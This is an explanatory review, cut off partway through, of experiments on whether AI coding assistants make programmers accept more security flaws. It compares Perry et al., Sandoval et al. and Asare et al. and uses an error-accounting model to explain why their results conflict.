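# Why experiments disagree on whether AI assistants make users accept more errors

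## What accepting an error means and when it makes the work worse

AI assistants are programs, built on language models, that propose code or text for a person to accept, change or reject. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. If that text includes source code, the model can also write code. Programmers were among the first people to use these assistants at work. Researchers soon began to ask whether people with an assistant hand in work with more errors than people without one, and they have found conflicting answers.

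Two experiments from 2022 reached conflicting conclusions about whether AI assistants make users' code less secure. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 47 participants, most of them students, the 33 given an assistant wrote less secure code than the other 14. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 58 students, the half given an assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the other half, which the researchers took to mean no new security risk. Both assistants ran on models from OpenAI's Codex family.

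Participants in the two studies used these models differently. In the study by Sandoval and colleagues, they got inline completions. When they stopped typing for three quarters of a second, a suggestion appeared in grey at the cursor, and they could accept it with a keystroke or keep typing. In the study by Perry and colleagues, they typed requests into a separate panel and copied what they wanted into their own code, which is close to how people use a chat assistant today. Neither team tested a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands by itself and leaves the person to review the result.

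Both teams counted vulnerabilities, flaws in code that an attacker could exploit. Researchers often label these with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of software weakness. One student in the study by Sandoval and colleagues handed in a function that writes a shopping-list item into a fixed-size block of memory. The function used the C command `sprintf`, which doesn't limit how much text it writes, so anyone who stores a very long item name can make the program write past the end of the block and over adjacent memory. This is CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, which ranked first on the 2022 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. A similar command, `snprintf`, takes a maximum length and avoids the problem. The function still passed the basic tests. It was functional code, meaning code that runs and does what the task asked, whether or not it is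 secure.

### Wrong suggestions and missed checks

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on decision aids in simulated flight, distinguishes two kinds of error that an assistant can lead a person to make. In an error of commission, the person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the aid gives no warning and the person misses a problem they could have noticed.

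Perry and colleagues saw what look like errors of both commission and omission. One participant asked the assistant for a function that adds a student to a database. The code it returned pasted the user's input straight into the database command, so an attacker could exploit it by typing commands into the name field. The participant copied the code into the editor, which is an error of commission.

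Omission is harder to see, because the suggestion may do what the person asked for. Another task was to open files only if they lie inside one permitted folder. A secure solution has to work out where a path leads, since a path can start in the permitted folder and still end outside it. Participants who got this right tended to know it already or to come across it while searching the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats both routes as automation bias and adds that the bias appears to vary in size by task, interface and accountability.

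### Comparing two groups

The experimenters in both 2022 studies chose at random who got the assistant, so skill, motivation and everything else that affects security should differ between the two groups only by chance. The remaining question is whether chance alone could explain the difference in the finished work.

The usual tool for this is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assistant had no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A larger p-value does not show that the effect is zero, because a small study has little statistical power, meaning little chance of detecting a modest effect that exists. To argue that an effect is small, Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one condition is worse than another by less than a margin fixed in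 advance. A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect.

Studies often report yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether code is secure, as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference. On the database task in the study by Perry and colleagues, 36% of assisted participants wrote secure code, against 50% of unassisted participants. The odds are 0.56 and 1, so the odds ratio is 0.56. Readers often confuse this with the ratio of the two percentages, 0.72, which sounds less dramatic.

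Perry and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and years of programming. Their estimate corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.53 for secure code (p = 0.056). The 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 1.02, so the pooled data are consistent with a very large drop in the odds of secure code and, just barely, with no drop.

### The accounting

Suppose that a piece of work consists of many small parts, each of which ends up either right or wrong. Four quantities then matter:

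- b, the baseline error rate: how often people leave an error in a part when they work without the assistant
- a, the share of the assistant's suggestions that are wrong
- c, the catch rate: the share of wrong suggestions that the person notices and rejects or repairs
- u, the share of the work that the person takes from the assistant

A part that comes from the assistant ends up wrong if the suggestion was wrong and the person did not catch it, which happens with probability a·(1−c). A part that the person does alone ends up wrong with probability b, provided people do the rest of the work as well as before. The error rate with the assistant is therefore

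u·a·(1−c) + (1−u)·b

Subtracting b gives the net effect, the difference in errors between finished work done with the assistant and finished work done without it:

u·[a·(1−c) − b]

The work gets worse only if a·(1−c), the rate of assistant errors the user misses, exceeds b, the rate of errors the user would have made without the assistant. Heavier use makes the effect larger but cannot change its direction.

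In a made-up example, 40% of suggestions are wrong (a = 0.4), people catch a quarter of the wrong ones (c = 0.25), and half of the work comes from the assistant (u = 0.5). The error rate in the assistant's half is then a·(1−c) = 0.30. A skilled person with a baseline error rate of 0.2 goes to 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, which is worse. A novice with a baseline of 0.5 goes to 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, which is better, even though both accept wrong suggestions equally often.

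The assistant does no net harm once the user's catch rate reaches 1 − b/a. The skilled person would have to catch half of the wrong suggestions to break even. The novice has no such threshold, because the assistant is wrong less often than the novice is, and even a novice who caught nothing would end at 0.45. A team that recruited only beginners and one that recruited only professionals could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

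### Overreliance and net effect

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting an assistant's output although it is wrong, which corresponds to a low c in the accounting. Heavy use alone is not overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well, and that counting agreements does not measure whether that person can tell good advice from bad. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how far 47 people's writing came to resemble an assistant's suggestions, but Welzel and Vincent had checked every suggestion for accuracy beforehand. They therefore measured something like u in a setting where a was zero, and they call it adoption, which they distinguish from overreliance.

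Some researchers use a stricter definition. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person over-relies only if they decide correctly, then see wrong advice and switch. Measuring this requires recording the person's decision before they see the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes the same measure as a way to separate automation bias from other mistakes.

The stricter definition explains why the skilled person and the novice fare so differently. If the person's errors and the assistant's errors are independent, then among the parts that come from the assistant, the skilled person accepts a wrong suggestion in place of what would have been correct work in 0.30 × 0.8 = 24% of cases, and the novice does so in 0.30 × 0.5 = 15%. The assistant replaces an error with correct work in 0.70 × 0.2 = 14% of the skilled person's cases and 0.70 × 0.5 = 35% of the novice's.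 On these parts, the assistant therefore lowers the skilled person's accuracy by 10 percentage points and raises the novice's by 20.

People can over-rely on an assistant and still perform better with it than without it. Skitka had 80 students monitor instruments in a flight simulator through 100 events. Half the students had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. On six events the computer stayed silent, and the aided students missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. On six others the computer gave a wrong instruction, and the aided students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. This is overreliance under any definition, but over all 100 events the aided students responded correctly 88.67 times on average and the unaided students 83.68 times, because the computer was right on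 the other 88 events.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to report the same experiment. According to its abstract, the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones. Someone who reads only the abstract will get the wrong idea of the total.

The two effects can also cancel. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI system's plan was unsafe, with and without help. When people saw three candidate answers from a model, their accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%. On the items that the model itself got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the items that the model got right, it rose by 7.3 points. The model was right on 65.3% of items, so the gain was worth about 4.8 points overall and the loss about 5.6, and the difference is the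 small drop in the total. (The researchers caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not isolate the causal effect of the help.)

AI help does not always lower the catch rate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had little confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions where the model's suggestions were right, on which accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the suggestions were wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

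Researchers can also use a study with an unaided control group to estimate how often an assistant must be wrong before it does more harm than good. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%, compared with having no advice. If both percentages apply to the same baseline, the advice would have to be wrong in about 40% of cases before it increased total errors.

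### Which quantity a study measures

Much of the conflict in the literature comes from comparing studies that measure different terms of the formula.

| Kind of study | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-group experiment | The net effect, and b from the unaided group | Which of u, a and c produced the effect |
| Test of the assistant alone | a | b, c and u |
| Experiment with planted errors | c, at a value of a that the experimenters choose | a in normal use, and b unless some people work unaided |
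| Experiment that varies skill, instructions or interface | How b, c or u shifts | The net effect, unless some people work unaided |
| Records of everyday use | u, and sometimes the errors in finished work | b, since the same people's unaided work is missing |

A planted error is a wrong suggestion that experimenters deliberately put into the assistant's output. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a study with 77 participants and scored how much of the false information remained in the participants' final answers. Even if that score is high, the assistant could still improve the work overall, because the experimenters set its error rate rather than measuring it.

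Good logs can be used to estimate more than one term in the formula. Sandoval and colleagues traced each line and each bug in the assisted students' code to its source. Suggestions, some of them edited, accounted for 34% of the lines and 36% of the bugs. The students wrote 60% of the lines themselves and introduced 63% of the bugs. Per line, a·(1−c) was therefore almost equal to the students' own error rate, so the formula predicts a net effect close to zero.

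### Where the formula is too simple

The weakest assumption is that people do the rest of the work as well as before, which omission violates. If the novice in the example stops looking things up and their own error rate climbs from 0.5 to 0.7, the whole gain disappears. The rate could also fall if people spent the time they save on checking. Sandoval and colleagues had raised that possibility, but the students in their study did not seem to use the extra productivity to fix bugs.

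The four quantities also depend on one another. People use an assistant less after they have seen it fail, so u falls as a rises, though perhaps not by much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched a diagram-drawing tool make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases and then bid money for the chance to use it. The average bid was 27 cents at the 10% error rate, 24 cents at 30% and 21 cents at 50%, so five times as many errors lowered it by less than a quarter.

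The catch rate also depends on *a*, how often the assistant errs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks a draft until another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute of later work. If the worker knows how often the assistant errs, a better assistant speeds up the work, but the share of drafts with an uncaught error stays the same until the assistant is good enough that the worker stops checking. That share is about 0.85% if an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. A worker who thinks the assistant errs a tenth as often as it does lets through up to ten times as many errors.

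Lijo tested the effect of such misplaced trust on AI reviewers, so the evidence about people is indirect. When the true error rate was 30%, reviewers told the correct rate let no wrong numbers through, while those told it was 3% let one through in 22.5% of briefs. Work can also get worse without any misjudgment. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a model in which workers who are only slightly worse at verifying can rationally delegate much more and check much less, and the quality of their work can fall even though the assistant has improved.

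People also tend to miss the errors they would make themselves. A programmer who does not know that a file path can lead out of its folder will write that flaw unaided and fail to spot it in a suggestion, so c tends to be low where b is high. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes a related case, in which the assistant mostly repeats what the person already knows and the person misuses the repetition. If more than half of the assistant's information overlaps with the person's, the assistant improves decisions only above a certain level of capability, and a weak assistant makes them worse than having no assistant.

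Finally, the formula weights all errors equally, so two groups with equal counts can carry very different risks. The shopping-list function had two weaknesses besides the out-of-bounds write, and one of them, a reliance on undefined behaviour, is so minor that Sandoval and colleagues remark that some would call it negligible. Lijo's remedy is to report the break-even point, the amount of harm per error at which the verdict changes. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to put right later. A vulnerability in widely used software may do far more harm than the loss of 600 minutes.

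## The experiment that found less secure code

Perry and colleagues at Stanford University ran their experiment in 2022. They posted a first version of the paper that November, revised it in December and published the final version in 2023. Some of the numbers changed between versions, and in a study this small, changing two answers can determine whether a result holds.

### Who took part and what they did

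The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model trained on public code. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives two shutdown dates for the model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, so nobody can now repeat the experiment with it. Researchers have since run similar experiments with newer assistants. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 participants did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), the researchers calculated that they needed 159 developers to compare free Gemini, paid Gemini and no AI.

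Perry and colleagues had far fewer participants. They recruited students at two large US universities and professional programmers from four companies, and gave each a $30 gift card. To screen out people who could not program, they asked what a short loop would print. Of 54 recruits, 47 passed and finished. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals.

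The researchers randomly gave about two in three participants the assistant, because they also wanted to observe how people use one. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's result in every comparison.

Everyone had up to two hours, an editor in which to write and run code, and a web browser. The assisted group also had the panel for typing requests. The researchers told all participants that they would solve "security-related programming problems", so even the unassisted group was more alert to security than a programmer on an ordinary day might be. There were five tasks:

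- **Encryption (Python):** write one function that encrypts a piece of text with a given key and another that decrypts it.
- **Signing (Python):** sign a message with a given ECDSA key. ECDSA is a standard method for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message.
- **Sandboxed directory (Python):** open a file only if it lies inside one permitted folder, `/safedir`.
- **Database (JavaScript):** add a student's name and age to a database table.
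- **C strings (C):** turn a whole number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000".

A sixth task, to display a user's input in a browser window, turned out to be too vague, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

Two raters graded each answer for correctness and security. They set aside answers that were blank or needed major changes to run, and answers whose security they could not determine. They rated the rest as secure, partially secure or insecure, and the definitions of these ratings differed by task. Encryption code, for instance, was only partially secure if it did not protect the message against tampering, and insecure if it used a trivial cipher. The researchers wrote these definitions after reviewing the participants' mistakes, which left them some room for judgment. But the raters mostly agreed on security, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement)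 ranging from 0.68 to 0.88.

### Results task by task

The table shows how many people wrote a fully secure answer. The figures for the sandboxed directory and the database come from the 2023 paper, and the others come from the first version. The head counts were calculated from the percentages.

| Task | Secure with the assistant (33 people) | Secure without it (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% (7) | 43% (6) |
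| Signing | 3% (1) | 21% (3) |
| Sandboxed directory | 12% (4) | 29% (4) |
| Database | 36% (12) | 50% (7) |
| C strings | 21% (7) | 21% (3) |

The assisted group did worse on four tasks and the same on the fifth. Pooling all five gave the estimate in the previous section, which fell just short of statistical significance. The results for single tasks come from very few people, and some look weaker when examined closely.

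Signing has the largest ratio between the groups, but it compares one secure answer from 33 people with the assistant to three from 14 without it. Perry and colleagues called the difference significant in the first version of their paper (p < 0.05) and gave p = 0.1 in a later one. An ECDSA signature usually needs a fresh random number each time, and an attacker who can predict the number can work out the signing key. In that first version, the raters graded 64% of answers in each group partially secure, meaning that weak randomness was their only flaw, and found none insecure. They could not grade 11 of the 33 answers with the assistant and 2 of the 14 without it, so on this task the assistant seems to have left more people without a gradable answer.

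Code for the database task had to avoid SQL injection, the name-field attack from the previous section. The safe method is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the data to the database separately. The assistant sometimes wrote one, but more often it joined the user's input and the command into a single string. Perry and colleagues (2023) report that 36% of participants with the assistant handed in code open to injection, compared with 7% of those without it (p = 0.041).

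In their results table, however, the second figure is 21%, or three people instead of one. The p-value fits the smaller count, since a standard test for two proportions gives 0.041 for 12 of 33 versus 1 of 14, and about 0.3 for 12 of 33 versus 3 of 14. Nine unassisted participants had secure answers in the first version of the paper, and seven did in the published version. Most likely, the researchers regraded two answers and did not update the sentence. If so, the gap in injection flaws could easily be due to chance.

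The encryption result is somewhat stronger. Seven of the 33 participants with the assistant wrote secure code, compared with six of the 14 without it, and the assisted group was significantly more likely to use a trivial cipher. When a request closely followed the wording of the task, the assistant returned a function that combined each character of the message with a character of the key, repeating the key when it ran out. This function encrypts and decrypts correctly, but anyone who can guess a long enough stretch of the message can recover the key. Assisted participants also wrote correct solutions less often (67% compared with 79%).

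In the sandboxed directory task, the clearest difference was in how participants handled symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. An attacker who can place such a link in the permitted folder can use it to reach a file outside. Assisted participants were much more likely to overlook this (p = 0.019). But with several kinds of mistake tested across five tasks, a few small p-values are likely to occur by chance.

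The C task shows no overall harm, and nobody copied the assistant's output directly. The model often answered in JavaScript or Go, and one participant sent it 21 requests trying to get C. Participants took 31 minutes on average, compared with 11 to 14 on the other tasks. In the formula, u was close to zero, so we would expect a net effect near zero. The two groups had equal scores, but their answers differed. Two of the unassisted group's three secure answers did not work at all, and neither did three of the assisted group's seven. Some assisted participants also made an error that nobody in the other group made. They handled negative numbers by multiplying them by −1, a simple step for which several had used the assistant. An ordinary integer in C usually ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so this fails for the lowest number, whose positive counterpart is too large to store.

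### How the flaws got through

Perry and colleagues watched the screen recordings to trace where each mistake came from. Participant 1008, who had been programming for 44 years, asked the assistant for code to sign a message. The code it returned was correct but lacked a line to load a library. The participant worked out from the error messages that the missing library was `ecdsa`, added it, wrote tests, saw them pass and handed the code in. The library's documentation includes a warning that it is not secure, a problem that testing whether the function signs messages correctly would not have revealed.

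Participant 1010 had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class. On the encryption task, the assistant returned code that used AES, a strong standard cipher, in a mode that produces an authentication tag along with the encrypted text. The tag is a short check value that lets the recipient detect tampering. The code did not return the tag, so the participant assumed it was unnecessary and submitted an answer that could not detect tampering. Participant 1010 was one of the two most experienced programmers in the study, so long experience evidently does not always prevent this kind of error.

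Participant 1004 did ask for the security property, telling the assistant, after it wrote a function that opened a file, not to open anything outside `/safedir`. The new function checked whether the path began with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. But two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so `/safedir/../secrets.txt` passes the check and leads outside `/safedir`.

In each case the code did what the participant had checked for. Perry and colleagues attribute the assistant's choices partly to its training data, since public code includes class assignments, deliberate examples of vulnerabilities and code that used to be secure. In slides from a 2023 lecture, they state more firmly than in the paper that assisted participants relied on the assistant instead of the documentation, which unassisted participants did visit.

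The way participants asked also mattered. They sent an average of 4.6 requests per task, but only 1% of requests mentioned security or safety. Many pasted the assistant's previous answer into the next request. Participant 1036 did this repeatedly on the signing task, and so kept the `ecdsa` library from one answer to the next. Pasting in previous answers was much less common among the requests that led to secure answers.

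The researchers conclude from the recordings that the assistant was involved in at least half of the assisted group's mistakes of every kind, and usually in more than half. It had a part in ten of that group's 12 injection flaws. This is good evidence of where the bad code came from but weaker evidence that the assistant made things worse, because the same people might have made the same mistakes alone. In the signing task, the assistant was involved in most of the assisted group's cases of weak randomness, but the unassisted group had the same problem just as often.

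### Confidence, trust and editing

After the tasks, participants rated statements such as "I think I solved this task securely" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On every task, the assisted group was on average more confident that its answers were secure, though it often wrote less secure code. The difference in confidence was clearest among people whose answers were insecure. On the encryption task, the assisted participants in this group gave an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for the unassisted ones. The unassisted average comes from only about three people, but Perry and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on all five tasks. Among people with secure answers, the results were mixed.

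A programmer who believes that insecure code is secure has no reason to ask a colleague to look at it or to go back to it later, as someone who doubted it might. Participant 1040 could not remember a detail about the key on one task and wrote, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

Participants with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than participants with secure ones. On the sandboxed directory task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in it to produce secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. On the signing task the averages were 3.53 and 1.0, although the 1.0 appears to be the rating of the one assisted person who got that task right. Participants were surveyed after the work, so the ratings can't show whether trust led people to check less or whether people who knew enough to write secure code noticed the assistant's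 mistakes and trusted it less.

Perry and colleagues also measured the edit distance between each final answer and the assistant's closest output, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. They found that 87% of secure answers required significant edits, while insecure and partially secure answers ranged from near copies to code with little resemblance to the assistant's. The researchers suggest that secure solutions may need informed changes from the user. That is plausible, and it would mean that most of the secure answers came from people who had a high catch rate or wrote much of the code themselves. But a good function written from scratch would also be far from the assistant's output, so the 87% includes both people who corrected a suggestion and people who never used one.

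Participants could raise the model's temperature, which makes its output more varied. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it wrote insecure code, compared with 70% of those who did not. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may only reflect how comfortable participants were with programming tools, since they chose their own settings.

### What the researchers say about its limits

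Perry and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Most of their participants were students. Professional developers use these assistants more regularly, and they may know more about security and have more reason to test their code. The time limit was artificial, and no participant's job depended on the result. The panel's position and response delay may have affected how people used it. Tracing a mistake to its source was partly subjective, and detecting subtler effects, such as that of a participant's native language, would require a larger sample.

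Srivastava stressed that the results do not completely condemn code-generating systems, according to SoS-VO's *Code-Generating AI Can Introduce Security Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article. She also stressed that the participants lacked the skills to spot the vulnerabilities, and that such systems are dependable for low-risk work such as exploratory research code.

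## Four experiments that found no clear difference

Four other teams have compared the security of code that programmers wrote with and without an AI assistant, and none found a clear difference. The experiment by Sandoval and colleagues dates from the same year as the one at Stanford, and the other three teams published between 2024 and 2026. Finding no clear difference could mean that the assistant has little effect, that it prevents some flaws and adds others, that the study was too small to tell, or that nearly everyone makes the same mistakes with or without help.

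### A linked list in C

Sandoval and colleagues at New York University asked students to write a shopping-list program in C. The items form a linked list, in which each item is stored in its own block of memory with the address of the next one. The programmer has to request each block, keep track of the addresses, and release the block when its item is removed. The researchers chose this task because mistakes in these steps cause many of the most serious vulnerabilities in C programs.

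The program has 12 functions for tasks such as adding an item at a given position, swapping two items or saving the list to a file. The researchers wrote one and left the other 11 to the students. To leave room for mistakes, they made the design awkward by counting positions from one, although programmers usually count from zero, and by giving the maximum length of a printed item on only one line near the top of the file. The students had two weeks and could use anything on the internet but could not ask each other for help with the code. They could run a set of basic tests. Each received $50 whether or not they finished every function.

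The assistant ran on code-cushman-001, the fastest Codex model, and suggested at most 64 tokens at a time. A token is about four characters, so a suggestion could be a few lines long.

Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 handed in code, 29 in each group. The other 47 dropped out after the random assignment, which could have made the groups differ if, for example, struggling students gave up more often without the assistant. The two groups of students who stayed reported similar backgrounds, with 14 in the assisted group and 15 in the other saying they were writing their first linked list in C.

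Finding the flaws took 66 hours. Automatic tools missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms, so three of the researchers read all 58 submissions together, without knowing which group each came from. A third of the submissions did not compile into a program that could run. To avoid discarding all of these, the researchers tested each function separately, inside a program whose other functions they knew to be correct.

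The assisted students wrote more code (an average of 281 lines, compared with 248) and handed in more functions that compiled (204, compared with 139). They did slightly better on the tests, but the difference in functionality was not statistically significant.

To measure security, the researchers calculated each student's flaws per line of code. They compared the groups on all flaws and on severe flaws alone (types on the 2022 top-25 list), both in functions that compiled and in those that also passed the basic tests. The assisted group had the lower average in all four comparisons. The largest gap, 22%, was for severe flaws in functions that passed the tests.

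The researchers used a non-inferiority test to check whether the assisted group's rate of severe flaws could be more than 10% above the other group's. The margin is relative, so if unassisted students left 100 severe flaws in some amount of code, assisted students would have to leave fewer than 110 in the same amount. For functions that compiled, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 10% (p = 0.04). For functions that passed the tests, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06), though the paper calls the result for severe flaws significant without making this distinction. The researchers took the 10% margin from medical trials and acknowledge that software security has no agreed value. The choice of denominator also matters, since the assisted group had slightly more severe flaws per function (2.21 compared with 2.09).

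The totals also combine differences in opposite directions. Among functions that passed the tests, assisted students left more severe flaws in those that read or wrote data, such as loading the list from a file, and fewer in some with more complicated logic, such as swapping two items. But only four students in each group wrote a loading function that passed, so the results for individual functions are weak evidence.

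### Where the students' bugs came from

The editor logged the suggestions that students accepted, so the researchers could trace each of the 564 flaws in the assisted group's code to its source. A program searched the finished file for each accepted suggestion, starting with the latest, first for an exact match and then for a version with up to about half of the text changed. Code that students wrote themselves contained 63% of the flaws, close to its 60% share of the lines. Another 16% of the flaws came from suggestions that students kept word for word, and 20% from suggestions that they edited.

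Sandoval and colleagues suggest that the model was about as error-prone as its users because it continues the text it receives, so its suggestions tend to match the quality of the code the student has already written. If that is right, the two error rates were similar partly because of how inline completion works, and a stronger programmer would have received better suggestions from the same model.

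The attribution is less certain for some flaws than for others. The most common flaw in the experiment was not checking that an address is valid before the program uses it. A missing check has no line of its own, so its attribution depends on who wrote the surrounding code.

The researchers could follow one flaw through the whole two weeks because it was easy to recognize. A function that adds an item to the list receives the address of the text that holds the item's name. Storing that address is easy but unsafe, because another part of the program may later release the text and leave the list pointing at memory that now holds something else. Copying the text into new memory avoids this. Using released memory is called use after free (CWE-416), and it was more common in the assisted group.

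To find where the flaw first appeared, the researchers searched the assistant's suggestions and the snapshots of each student's file that the system saved every minute. They list 24 assisted students whose finished code contained the flaw. It appeared first in a suggestion for 17 students and in the student's own file for the other seven. Once a student had written the flaw, the assistant usually suggested it too. Across the 24 students, the assistant made 230 suggestions with this flaw, and the students accepted 53. One student saw 69 and accepted five. The student who accepted the most (ten) also had the most copies in the finished file (five). Four students accepted no flawed suggestions but still had the flaw in their finished code.

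These numbers do not establish a catch rate of 77%. The list leaves out students who avoided the flaw altogether, and the assistant could offer the same line again each time a student paused. A student who rejected a suggestion five times and then accepted it did not catch the error.

### The same model with nobody at the keyboard

Sandoval and colleagues also generated 30 complete solutions with no person involved, ten from each of three Codex models, and called these "autopilot". A script asked the model for one function at a time, gave it as much of the existing file as it could take in, and accepted the first answer that compiled. After ten failed attempts, the script moved on to the next function. This imitates a user who accepts any code that compiles.

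The autopilot runs completed more functions than either group of students, mostly because the script kept trying until its code compiled. They did slightly worse than the assisted students on the basic tests and slightly better on a longer set of tests that the students had not seen.

Because the security audit was slow, the researchers audited only five of the 30 solutions, all five from code-cushman-001, the model the students had used. These contained 99 severe flaws in 49 functions that compiled, or 2.02 per function, compared with 2.09 for the unassisted students. In the formula, a was close to b. Even a student who caught nothing would therefore have ended up with about as many severe flaws as one working alone, and the net effect would have been small whatever the students did with the suggestions. Five runs of one model are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the line-by-line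 count.

The kinds of flaw differed, however. Out-of-bounds writes, like the one in the shopping-list function with `sprintf`, were far less common in the autopilot code than in either group's code. In the function that turns an item into text, the researchers counted three such flaws in five autopilot versions, 16 in 21 unassisted versions and 26 in 26 assisted ones. On this function, the students with the assistant did worse than the model alone or the students without it, although the numbers are small.

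The researchers found no conclusive evidence that assistants increase security flaws, and conclude that the concerns may have been overstated. They call for larger studies with more varied participants. Sandoval (2026) cautions in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that code no worse than the control group's is not necessarily safe, since both groups left plenty of bugs. The paper gives a density of 0.15 bugs per line, or about one every seven lines. Sandoval adds that C is hard for everyone, so a high error rate in both groups can hide a difference between them, and that the result could reverse for a web application, where the typical flaws involve injection and login checks.

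### One problem with Copilot, one without

*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024) loosely replicated the two 2022 experiments because their results disagreed. It used GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant then based on Codex, instead of a custom-built tool. The participants were 19 graduate students, four undergraduates and two professionals. Nineteen of the 25 had never used Copilot.

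Each participant solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. One problem was to write an application's sign-in function, which takes a user's name and password. The other was to write code that carries out a series of payments listed in a file and then renames the file. The researchers varied which problem came first and which one allowed Copilot, and they told everyone to write secure code.

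When the same people work with and without an AI assistant, differences in skill largely cancel out, which makes a small study more informative. Asare and colleagues lost most of this advantage because the payments problem turned out to be much harder than the sign-in problem, taking participants 43 minutes on average compared with 27. They therefore analysed the two problems separately. Within each problem, different people worked with and without Copilot, so the study in effect became two small two-group experiments.

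Two raters checked each solution for 11 types of flaw on the sign-in problem and 12 on the payments problem, and almost always agreed. A solution's security score is the percentage of these types that it avoided. The researchers analysed only the scores of solutions that compiled and passed a basic test, which left 20 for the sign-in problem and 18 for the payments problem.

| Problem | Mean score with Copilot | Mean score without | Median with Copilot | Median without | p |
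|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 77.3 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0.44 |
| Payments | 56.7 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 0.36 |

The groups differed by an average of less than one flaw per solution. On the sign-in problem, participants with Copilot left an average of 2.5 of the 11 types of flaw, and those without it left 2.1. On the payments problem, participants with Copilot left 5.2 of the 12 types, and those without it left 6.0. Dividing the total number of flaws by these averages gives ten people in each group, except for the group without Copilot on the payments problem, which had eight. More people may have failed to finish this harder problem without Copilot, and if they were the weaker programmers, the comparison makes Copilot look slightly worse than it was.

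Asare and colleagues also report that, among the 17 people with a valid solution to both problems, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without it. However, 15 of the 17 scored higher on the sign-in problem than on the payments problem, so this split depends mostly on which problem each person solved with Copilot.

Participants used Copilot heavily, whereas hardly anyone used the model's code in the C task of the Stanford experiment. They accepted about 84% of Copilot's suggestions, later editing about a fifth of those, and everyone accepted at least six. If Copilot's errors had been much more frequent than the participants' own, this heavy use should have made the difference easier to see. The researchers could not trace individual flaws to Copilot or to the participant, because people edited and combined suggestions so freely. They found no type of flaw that was clearly more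 or less common with Copilot. Memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, were the most frequent, with 20 cases with Copilot and 17 without.

Asare and colleagues suggest that participants who struggled with the harder problem may have settled for any solution, secure or not, while Copilot's suggestions took no less account of security than on the easier one. Participants did edit fewer of the suggestions they accepted on the harder problem (17%, compared with 22%), which fits this explanation. If it is right, an assistant could harm people who give security as much weight as function, a possibility the researchers also raise. But even if Copilot had no effect, more than a third of such experiments would show a difference this large by chance between solutions written with and without it, so there may be no effect to explain. To find out, the researchers suggest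 giving two groups several problems of graded difficulty.

### Freelancers with free and paid Gemini

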